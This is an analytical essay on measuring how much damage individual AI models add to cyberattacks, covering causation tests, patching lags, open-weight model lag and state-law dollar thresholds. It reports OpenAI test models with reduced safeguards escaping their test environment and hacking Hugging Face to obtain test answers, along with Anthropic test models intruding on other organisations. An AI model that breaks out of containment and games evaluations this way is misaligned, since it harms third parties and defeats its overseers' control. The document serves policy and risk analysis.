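Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims for email fraud in the six months before a release and 1,200 in the six months after. Claims for the comparison crime rise from 500 to 525. Email fraud claims grew by 20% and the comparison claims by 5%, so the estimated effect is 1.20 ÷ 1.05, or a rise of about 14%. With this many claims, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 33%. With ten times as many, it narrows to between 9% and 20%. A large insurer, or several that pooled their data, could therefore detect an effect that would not show up in global totals. Counting claims instead of dollars also keeps one very large loss from dominating the result.

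The method assumes that the two crimes would have grown at the same rate without the model. Nobody can fully check this, but it is more credible if the two crimes rose and fell together for several years before the release. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because criminals adopt a model gradually and competing models may come out within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Comparing languages might avoid some of this. If a new model writes much better Hungarian than any earlier one but only slightly better English, fraud against Hungarian speakers should rise more than fraud against English speakers.

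Outages could be more informative than releases because they happen suddenly. When a service fails for a few hours, attackers who depend on it have to stop or switch to another model, and the timing of the outage has little to do with how many attacks they had planned. A drop in fraudulent emails during outages would indicate how much of the volume depends on that model. Researchers would also have to check the following hours, since some attackers would catch up then. Because attackers could still use rival models, the result would measure what the model adds beyond the other AI available.

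New safeguards offer a similar opportunity. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now automatically blocks some prohibited cyber requests on its most capable models. If a company introduced a safeguard like this for a random half of its accounts and for the rest a month later, it could compare how many accounts in each half were later used in attacks. This would be close to a true experiment, although the company would never learn of many attacks. It would also have to justify leaving half of the accounts with weaker safeguards for a month.

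Insurers could also remove the investigation bias in figures like IBM's by picking claims at random and paying for an equally thorough search for AI use in each one. In the invented example of 400 breaches, a thorough search of 100 random cases would find AI use at about the same rate in large and small companies.

The figures from IBM, Semperis and Anthropic are counts, shares and averages, not comparisons like these. They are much more useful for showing where criminals use AI than for measuring what it changes. The closest precedent for such a comparison is the NotPetya study, which had a precise date and a known list of victims. Companies and insurers hold most of the equivalent records for AI, so outside researchers would need their cooperation.

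## How much of one attack's loss can be attributed to the model?

A dollar limit on a single incident applies to the loss from one attack, not to an average over many. To attribute part of that loss to a model, investigators have to establish that the attackers used it, then estimate what would have happened without it. Even establishing use is difficult because, as with the IBM and Anthropic data, the victim knows the loss while the AI company has the evidence of use. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company has logs, and investigators may have to seize the machines.

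### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruder reached some internal datasets and login credentials. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack within hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. But it still didn't know which model the system used, or whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one.

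Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had done it. The company had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with their safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. *The five-day gap*, an article for law firms, calls this a failure of attribution. Better records at Hugging Face might not have helped, because its log recorded what the agents did, not which model was directing them. A criminal would have had no reason to come forward as OpenAI did.

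Conversely, an AI company can find an intrusion that the victim missed. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed, so a survey of victims would have missed both cases.

Hugging Face had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, but neither its disclosure nor OpenAI's account gives a dollar figure for the damage. The sums in press reports don't measure Hugging Face's losses. For example, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate, and probably about $7 million. That cost fell on OpenAI, which may have diverted the computing from research instead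 of buying more.

Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for a much larger sum, $100 million of computing power, but *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants it for building cyber defences, so it isn't an estimate of the loss. A court may not estimate the loss soon either. In September, a non-profit sued OpenAI over the intrusion, but *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the non-profit is seeking an order against further hacking, not damages.

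Nobody has published the size of the loss. As far as anyone knows, no criminal was planning the same attack, so the intrusion would almost certainly not have occurred without OpenAI's test, and the whole loss counts as damage added by AI. Attributing the loss to one model is harder, because OpenAI blames a combination of models and either of the two it names might have succeeded alone. Some security researchers instead blame a badly configured test environment, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Both explanations could be right, since the intrusion may have required capable models as well as weak containment.

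### Ransom demands and shares of the work

In the 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations, the evidence of AI use was strong because the criminal used Anthropic's own service. But the published dollar figures are demands, not losses. The Japan Times (2025) gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000, while Anthropic (2025) says some demands exceeded $500,000. If all 17 demands fell within the newspaper's range, they totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

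The criminal's income was probably lower than that, and the victims' total loss could have been higher. If 30% of the victims paid, as Murray and colleagues assumed for ransomware, the criminal received about $0.4 million to $2.6 million. If every victim also spent the same study's figure of $650,000 on recovery, the total loss would rise by about $11 million. That recovery figure may be too high, because the criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking files. Even with recovery included, the total would have to be roughly a hundred times larger to approach $1 billion.

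Anthropic also reports that the model analysed the victims' stolen financial records to set the demands. The model may therefore have increased the damage from each successful attack as well as the chance of success.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a second case, an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary of the findings, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. That percentage does not measure how much of the damage AI caused.

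AI's share of the work on an attack equals its share of the damage only under strong assumptions. If AI did 80–90% of the hours of work on each attack, a team with a fixed number of hours could carry out five to ten times as many attacks, and 80–90% of them would not have happened without AI. AI then added 80–90% of the damage only if working time was the only limit, the team spent all the time it saved on further attacks, and every attack did equal harm. If the team could have assigned more people instead, AI may have saved it money without adding any damage. If an attack had an essential step that only AI could do, AI added all of the damage, however small its share of the work.

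### Four tests of causation

Suppose an attack costs a company $1.2 billion, and the attackers used an AI model that raised their chance of success from 20% to 30%. Courts have several tests for deciding whether something caused a loss, and these can lead to very different figures for the loss attributable to the model.

Under the standard test, but-for causation, the model caused the loss if the loss would not have occurred without it. Added damage is based on the same comparison between what happened with the model and what would have happened without it. If a successful attack would have cost the same with or without the model, the model added either the whole $1.2 billion loss or nothing, and nobody can observe which. In civil cases, claimants normally have to show that causation is more likely than not.

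Some courts ask whether the model was a substantial factor in causing the harm. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. A model that attackers used throughout the attack would seem to qualify. But in many cases the judge also tells the jury that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which is the but-for test.

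Material contribution can be a weaker requirement. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker became ill after breathing silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had materially contributed to the disease. By similar reasoning, a model may have contributed materially to the entire $1.2 billion loss, even though the attackers might well have succeeded without it. The comparison is imperfect because both sources added to the dust in the worker's lungs, whereas a model may help with a step that attackers would have completed anyway. California's law uses the term "materially contribute" without defining it.

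The fourth approach, probability of causation, gives an answer between zero and the full loss:

probability of causation = (chance of success with the model − chance without it) / chance with the model

In the example, the fraction of the loss attributable to the model is (30% − 20%) / 30%, or one third, so the expected added damage is $400 million. The US government uses a similar calculation to decide which nuclear weapons workers with cancer should receive compensation, because no medical test can show whether radiation caused a particular tumour.

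The one third is easiest to see across 100 such attacks. With the model, 30 succeed, and 20 of those would have succeeded without it. The model is therefore responsible for 10 of the 30 losses, or $12 billion of the $36 billion, but nobody can tell which 10. The $400 million is the average added damage across the 30 successful attacks, and the added damage of any single one is either $1.2 billion or zero.

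| Test | Loss attributed to the model in the example |
|---|---|
| But-for cause | $1.2 billion or nothing, with a one-in-three chance of $1.2 billion |
| Substantial factor | Possibly $1.2 billion, but nothing if the court also requires but-for cause and the claimant can't show it |
| Material contribution | Possibly $1.2 billion |
| Probability of causation | $400 million on average |

Before the attack, the expected added damage was $120 million, the extra 10% chance of success multiplied by $1.2 billion. It rises to $400 million afterwards because investigators know that the attack succeeded. Estimates made before a release and after an attack can therefore differ greatly without either being wrong.

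How much the model raised the chance of success affects the result as follows:

| Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Probability of causation | Expected added damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 9% | $109 million |
| 20% | 30% | 33% | $400 million |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | $600 million |
| 20% | 90% | 78% | $933 million |

A model is more likely than not the cause of a successful attack only if it more than doubled the attack's chance of success. If every victim in the example sued with only these percentages as evidence, all of them would lose, even though the model caused a third of their losses.

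The ratio of the two chances is also hard to measure. In the earlier example trial with 30 people per group, the success rate doubled, with a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.9 to 4.6. That gives a probability of causation of 50%, with an interval from zero to about 78%. For a $1.2 billion attack, the expected added damage could be between zero and about $940 million.

Courts have barely begun to apply these tests to AI. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets people sue for losses they suffer "by reason of a violation", but Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had ruled on how the act applies to the most advanced models. The lawsuit over Hugging Face cites a California law, AB 316, that prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That law helps establish who is responsible for a model's actions, but it doesn't help determine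 how much of a loss the model caused.

### What the $400 million assumes

The calculation assumes that the attackers would have made the same attempt without the model. If there was a 50% chance of that, their overall chance of success without it was 10%, and the expected added damage rises to $800 million. If they would never have tried, the expected added damage is the full $1.2 billion. The assumption matters for attackers with limited technical skills, like the extortionist with 17 victims.

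It also assumes that a successful attack would have cost the same without the model. If AI changed the cost too, the calculation becomes

expected added damage = loss with the model − (chance without the model / chance with it) × loss without the model

If the attack would have cost $900 million without AI, the expected added damage is $1.2 billion − (2/3 × $900 million) = $600 million.

The calculation also assumes that AI never makes an attack fail, but AI agents might set off alarms that a careful human would avoid. Suppose that of the 20 attacks that would succeed without AI, only 10 also succeed with it. AI then made the difference in 20 of the 30 successful attacks, so the probability of causation is two thirds rather than one third. But AI also caused 10 attacks to fail, so it still adds only 10 successes across all 100 attempts. Attributing $400 million to AI for each successful attack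 therefore still gives the correct total, but understates how much of the loss from those attacks AI caused.

Finally, the 20% and 30% chances of success have to fit this particular attack. Averages from a trial or a risk model can be badly wrong for a particular victim. If the company was poorly defended, the chance of success might have been 80% without AI and 85% with it, which gives expected added damage of about $71 million. If it was well defended, the chance might have been 1% without AI and 10% with it, which gives $1.08 billion.

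Logs from the AI company could narrow this range by showing how the attackers used the model. If they had been stuck for weeks until the model solved their problem, their chance of success without it was probably low. If they used it only to correct the spelling in a ransom note, their chance would probably have been almost the same without it.

### Attacks that AI only brings forward

Sometimes a model makes an attack happen earlier than it otherwise would. Suppose that without AI the same $1.2 billion attack would have occurred six months later. The company loses the money in both cases, so AI adds only the cost of losing it sooner, which is about $29 million at an interest rate of 5% a year. If the attack moves from 2027 to 2026, the 2026 total alone would overstate AI's effect, because AI adds $1.2 billion to losses in 2026 but removes the same amount from losses in 2027.

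A delay can also give the victim time to repair the weakness. If there is a 40% chance of a repair within the six months, the expected added damage rises to about $500 million. Both outcomes occurred among the smart contracts that Xiao and colleagues scanned. A thief robbed one, and a volunteer rescued the money in another.

If AI speeds up all of a gang's work, it leads to more attacks as well as earlier ones. A gang that needs three months for each attack instead of six can carry out four a year instead of two, so AI adds the damage from two extra attacks a year.

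### Losses with several causes

The but-for test fails when each of two causes was enough on its own to produce the loss. Suppose two gangs, each using a different model, wipe the same company's records on the same night, and either attack alone would have cost $1.2 billion. If only one of the models had been missing, the loss would have been the same, so by this test neither model caused it, although together they caused all of it.

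American courts have faced the same problem with fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. Minnesota's highest court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. This rule avoids the absurd result that nobody is responsible, but it only settles liability and doesn't estimate the added damage.

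When two causes are both necessary, the but-for test counts the same loss twice. If an attack required both an AI model and a stolen password, removing either would have prevented it. The test therefore attributes the full $1.2 billion to each, for a total of $2.4 billion. The same would apply to the Hugging Face intrusion if it required both the models and a badly configured test environment.

Shapley values, which Murray and colleagues used to divide an increase in losses among risk factors, would avoid this double counting. They would assign $600 million to each gang's model in one example, and $600 million each to the AI model and the stolen password in the other. This is a reasonable way to divide the loss, but it doesn't measure the damage a model added. Withdrawing one gang's model would have prevented none of the loss, while withdrawing the model used with the stolen password would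 have prevented all $1.2 billion.

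## Do defenders' gains and rival models cancel the added damage?

Most of the estimates so far are gross, and many cover AI as a whole rather than a single model. To find the net damage one model adds, an analyst has to subtract the losses that defenders prevent with it and the damage that attackers would soon have done with a rival model anyway. Both amounts could be large. But nobody has measured the prevented losses in dollars, and subtracting the damage attackers would have done with a rival lowers the figure for one model without lowering the total damage.

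### One flaw, two uses

When an AI model finds a flaw in a program, criminals can use the flaw to break in, and the program's owner can write a patch to fix it. Once users install the patch, the flaw is useless to attackers, including those who would have found it without AI. A model can therefore reduce damage below what it would have been otherwise, but only if users get the patch before attackers use the flaw.

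Suppose a model can immediately find 100 flaws in widely used software. Owners and users need six weeks to repair them all, and until then each flaw that attackers know about causes $1 million of damage a week. Without the model, attackers would have found only 10 of the flaws and used each for ten weeks, causing $100 million in damage.

| Who gets the model first | Damage with the model | Net added damage |
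|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the same day | $600 million | $500 million |
| Defenders, by four weeks | $200 million | $100 million |
| Defenders, by six weeks or more | None | −$100 million |

The example assumes that attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If attackers find different ones, the repairs help much less. Halstead and Righetti list this overlap, the time repairs take and each side's budget among the factors that decide whether AI favours attack or defence. They found no good data on any of these factors.

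An AI company can give defenders a head start by vetting users. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked ordinary users on every task. They never blocked security teams with permission to simulate attacks, who completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. A criminal who passed the vetting would have the same access.

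### Why repairs arrive late

After a model finds a flaw, people have to confirm that it is real, report it, write a patch and release it, and then users have to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than the other steps. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. Some people who maintain open-source software had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

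A finished patch still has to reach users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of 19 days between the public fix and its release to users, based on 18 Firefox patches. It estimates that a Windows patch takes about seven days to reach 90% of a company's centrally managed devices. Both are fast by industry standards. Patches for medical devices and factory equipment often have to wait for scheduled maintenance.

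A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Exploiting it often took attackers weeks in the past. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit, so a hospital that installed every patch within 30 days would have fixed those 16 in time. But in tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview produced working attacks from some Windows patches within hours, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. The same hospital would be exposed to such attacks for most of the month.

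Attackers don't need a restricted model to do this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did the same with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding and fixing more flaws can therefore add damage at organisations that are slow to install patches, while protecting others.

### What early access has achieved

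Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It added about 150 more in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has some of the clearest results. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. The new model doesn't account for the whole increase, because Mozilla's staff also greatly improved how they used AI models, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

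The Hacker News, citing an Anthropic survey of some Glasswing partners, reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. By October, reviewers had rated more than 33,000 flaws as serious, including flaws in open-source software. Both totals count verified flaws, whether or not anyone has repaired them.

Repairs are easier to follow in open-source software, where Anthropic scans the code itself and publishes its progress. The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* and the November ones from the dashboard of Anthropic (2026):

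| Stage | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but it is still low. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher and counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. It uses Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, which seems to be incomplete. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period, from a September figure that VulnCheck's earlier *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put at 421. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that neither total includes what partners quietly fix in their own products.

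Even at the dashboard's pace of about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to patch the other 4,458 reported flaws. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program, had rejected 19 of 34 reports.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is plausible for Firefox, which has a paid security team and updates itself, but much less plausible for a project maintained by a few volunteers. Even Firefox may not run out of flaws soon. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in a version two releases earlier, so a later model could well find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

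### What the repairs are worth

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the losses that these programmes prevented. The only dollar figure in Anthropic's May update is a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that a partner bank stopped with the model's help, which had nothing to do with repairing software. An estimate for repairs would need three quantities:

losses avoided = flaws repaired in time × chance that attackers would have exploited each one × loss per exploited flaw

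The share of repaired flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited is the hardest number to find. VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, or 0.45%. With only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 0.05% to 1.6%. If that rate applied to 33,000 serious flaws, and each exploited flaw would have cost $10 million (an invented figure), repairing them all would prevent between $180 million and $5.4 billion in damage.

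The true range is wider still. The rate may be too low, because owners patched many of these flaws before attackers could use them and attackers with AI would search harder, or too high, because publishing a flaw draws attention to it. The count of serious flaws is also doubtful. Among open-source flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. He also found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so those reports prevented no loss.

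### Attackers who move to weaker victims

Losses avoided at one organisation can reappear at another. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a year on large companies, and each attack costs the victim $5 million. The companies then use AI to improve their defences, and the criminals switch to small firms, where each attack costs $1 million. If the number of attacks stays the same, the yearly loss falls from $500 million to $100 million. But if the criminals carry out 400 attacks to keep up their income, the loss falls only to $400 million, and small firms bear all of it.

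The risk is greatest where defenders can't use the new models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run them, and proposes to reach these organisations through security companies and other intermediaries. It argues against limiting the strongest models to a few partners. Repairs to shared software also help small organisations if they install them. Defences that protect only one company's network are more likely to send attackers to other targets.

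When attackers switch targets, the effect of defences also becomes harder to measure because the comparison group changes too, as it probably did in the NotPetya study. If 80 attacks move from protected firms to unprotected ones, the defences will seem to work very well even though the total number of attacks hasn't changed.

### When a rival model arrives

Suppose a new model adds $2 billion a year in damage, and six months later a rival releases a model that is just as useful to attackers. Compared with what rivals would soon supply, the first model adds damage only during its lead:

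added damage = $2 billion a year × 0.5 years = $1 billion

The damage itself continues at $2 billion a year.

A rival model counts as a substitute only if attackers can use it, and strong safeguards on a closed model may prevent that. Some open-weight models have hardly any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a SaferAI test.

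In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. With that lead, the added damage in the example is $1 billion to $1.2 billion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap for GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end comes from tests of single skills and the high end from simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the larger jumps of April 2026, such as Mythos Preview.

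Multiplying by the lead also assumes that attackers adopt the model at once and that its release doesn't change when the rival comes out. If the damage rises steadily from zero to the full rate over the six months, the first model adds only $0.5 billion. It adds more if its release helps the rival's developer catch up, for instance by training on the first model's outputs. If the rival comes out after six months instead of eight as a result, the rival's damage starts two months earlier, and the first release adds about $1.3 billion.

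In the example, keeping the first model from attackers until the rival arrives still avoids $1 billion of damage and gives defenders time they can use, although Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restricting one model no longer matters much. If defenders prevent $0.25 billion of losses during the six months, and their repairs later prevent another $1 billion of damage from attackers using the rival model, even an unrestricted release lowers total damage by $0.25 billion. Whether the release raises or lowers total damage depends on the value of the repairs, which nobody has estimated.

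### A horizon of six to twelve months

Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI companies should count only the next 6 to 12 months of misuse when deciding which abilities need safeguards. Their first reason is that attackers can switch to open-weight models, which Halstead and Righetti estimate are about six months behind closed models.

The other reason is that many rules cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, while the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. Better methods cut it by an estimated factor of two to six each year. If a model needs three times the legal threshold today, an equally capable model would need between 0.5 and 1.5 times the threshold a year later, so it could soon fall outside the rules.

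This is a sensible horizon for one company's decision about its own safeguards, since those safeguards can't prevent what attackers do with someone else's model. If other developers stopped releasing comparable open-weight models, the first model's lead would last longer and its added damage would grow.

### Small additions and a large total

The same reasoning gives a misleading total if every developer uses it. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months, each adding $2 billion a year to the damage, and rivals match each one after six months. Every leading developer reports $1 billion for its release. After three years, the six reports sum to $6 billion, but the models have caused $21 billion in damage and are adding $12 billion a year. Nobody reports the other $15 billion, because the rivals can also say that someone else would have released a similar model.

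The forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers each release a dangerous model because they expect the other four to, all five forecasts will be correct, even though none of the damage would have occurred if they had all waited.

One remedy is to assess all models of similar ability together and compare the result with a world that has none of them. A regulator would then start from the full $2 billion a year for each generation and could require the same safeguards from every developer. A more modest rule would let a developer subtract only the damage attackers could do with models they can already use, not with models it expects rivals to release. The first developer in each generation would then have to report $2 billion a year until a substitute was available.

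But the joint figure can overstate how much damage a single company can prevent. If a foreign developer outside the agreement will release an open-weight equivalent in six months regardless, withholding one model permanently still avoids only $1 billion, plus whatever defenders gain from the delay. If a company published both figures, a regulator could see how much damage the company can prevent alone and how much would take joint action to prevent.

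## Can a dollar threshold be evaluated before a model is released?

A company or regulator needs a threshold to compare its estimate of added damage with. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at $1 billion in their laws on advanced AI. OpenAI uses $1 billion in one policy and hundreds of billions of dollars in another. None of these thresholds specifies how likely the damage must be or the period over which it is counted, and companies' pre-release tests measure what a model can do rather than how much damage it will cause.

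### Which attacks the state laws cover

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The other two states closely follow this definition.

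The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

This wording seems to leave out most attacks in which a person uses AI as a tool. A draft from July 2025 was much broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that month, the draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It also counted damage to "rights in money or property" and added up losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The difference matters for attacks like these, each of which causes $1.2 billion in damage in total:

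| Invented attack | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A gang directs an AI agent against one company | Counts | Probably doesn't count, because people supervise the agent |
| A gang uses AI to steal $12 million from each of 100 companies | Counts if the thefts form one scheme | Probably doesn't count, because people are in charge and each theft may be a separate incident |
| A person writes a worm with AI's help and releases it | Counts | Probably doesn't count, because the model didn't carry out the attack |
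| An AI agent escapes from a test and destroys a company's records | Counts | Probably counts |

It is unclear what counts as meaningful supervision. If a criminal starts an agent and checks on it once a day for a week, a court would have to decide whether that qualifies. Worms written by people would probably be excluded, which is especially important because WannaCry and NotPetya are among the few attacks that plausibly cost $1 billion or more.

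The clause also affects which evidence is relevant. RAND's trial of 157 people measured how much AI helps human attackers, which has little bearing on attacks without human supervision. The AI Security Institute's tests of agents on simulated networks are closer to what the law covers.

The enacted law defines property as tangible or intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency and destroyed data probably count, but it is doubtful that lost production does. The law excludes losses in the value of equity, so a fall in a company's share price can't count toward the $1 billion threshold. A September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

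### What the $1 billion figure does

California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. It doesn't forbid them to release a model that poses such a risk. The $1 billion figure therefore determines which risks a company must address, and the company largely decides how much risk to accept.

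Under this law, the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its framework under the law, says the company won't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so a regulator would find it hard to prove a violation from the damage estimate alone.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used a lower figure of $500 million and would have gone further by prohibiting the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that it was not informed by an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. That objection also applies to the $1 billion figure, since a larger figure is no easier to estimate.

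The definition in New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 is virtually identical to California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure without checking whether its damage estimate was sound.

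Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead shield developers from liability for more than $1 billion in property damage, provided they had a public safety plan and did not cause the incident intentionally or recklessly (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Experts said in April 2026 that it was unlikely to pass.

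Under such a bill, a developer could be liable for a $900 million attack but protected from liability for a $1.1 billion one. It would therefore have a reason to argue that lost production and customers' losses count as property damage, whereas under California's law it would have a reason to argue that they don't.

For federal law, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition in line with California's but suggested much stronger powers. One option would let a government agency act if a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency could fine the developer, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Errors in risk estimates would matter much more under such a law, because they could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one stay on it.

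### OpenAI's two amounts

OpenAI's newer policy uses California's $1 billion threshold, but its definition of cyber risk covers models that make it much easier for people to carry out large attacks, as well as attacks without human supervision. Its older *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars", which is at least 200 times the amount in the newer policy.

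OpenAI says that it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. Even the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti use as a rough upper limit for damage from a worm would fall below the threshold.

If OpenAI had derived its tests from these amounts, the two policies would need different tests. But the descriptions of their top cyber levels, "Critical" in the older policy and "Tier 3" in the newer one, are almost identical. A model reaches this level in either of two ways:

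- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The levels below, "High" and "Tier 2", also resemble each other. Both cover models that remove existing obstacles to scaling up attacks. None of these descriptions includes a dollar amount or a probability.

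OpenAI says in the newer policy that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, and that its tiers incorporate risk estimates. Those estimates may well inform its decisions, but the same ability is unlikely to mark the point at which both a $1 billion loss and a $200 billion loss become unacceptably probable. So the published tiers look more like expert judgements about which abilities are dangerous than conversions from dollar amounts.

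### The Astra decision

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that later solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions.

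On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

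OpenAI released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). None of the three announcements estimates the damage in dollars or the probability of severe harm.

The capability threshold was useful because it led to stricter controls within days, long before anyone could have produced a credible damage estimate. But crossing the highest threshold didn't rule out a release. OpenAI still released Astra because the company believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Tests of the model's abilities can't settle that judgement about the remaining risk.

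Safeguard tests provide some evidence. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of these requests that succeeded therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five.

Damage would not necessarily fall by a factor of five, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. The real figure could be much lower. Similar attempts tend to fail together, and OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse and initially gave only selected testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. To convert the refusal rate into dollars, an analyst would have to estimate how many attackers would persist and what they would do once they succeeded.

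OpenAI also made its judgement under the older policy, in which severe harm means losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Safeguards that make such losses acceptably rare could still leave $1 billion losses too common.

### Other companies' policies

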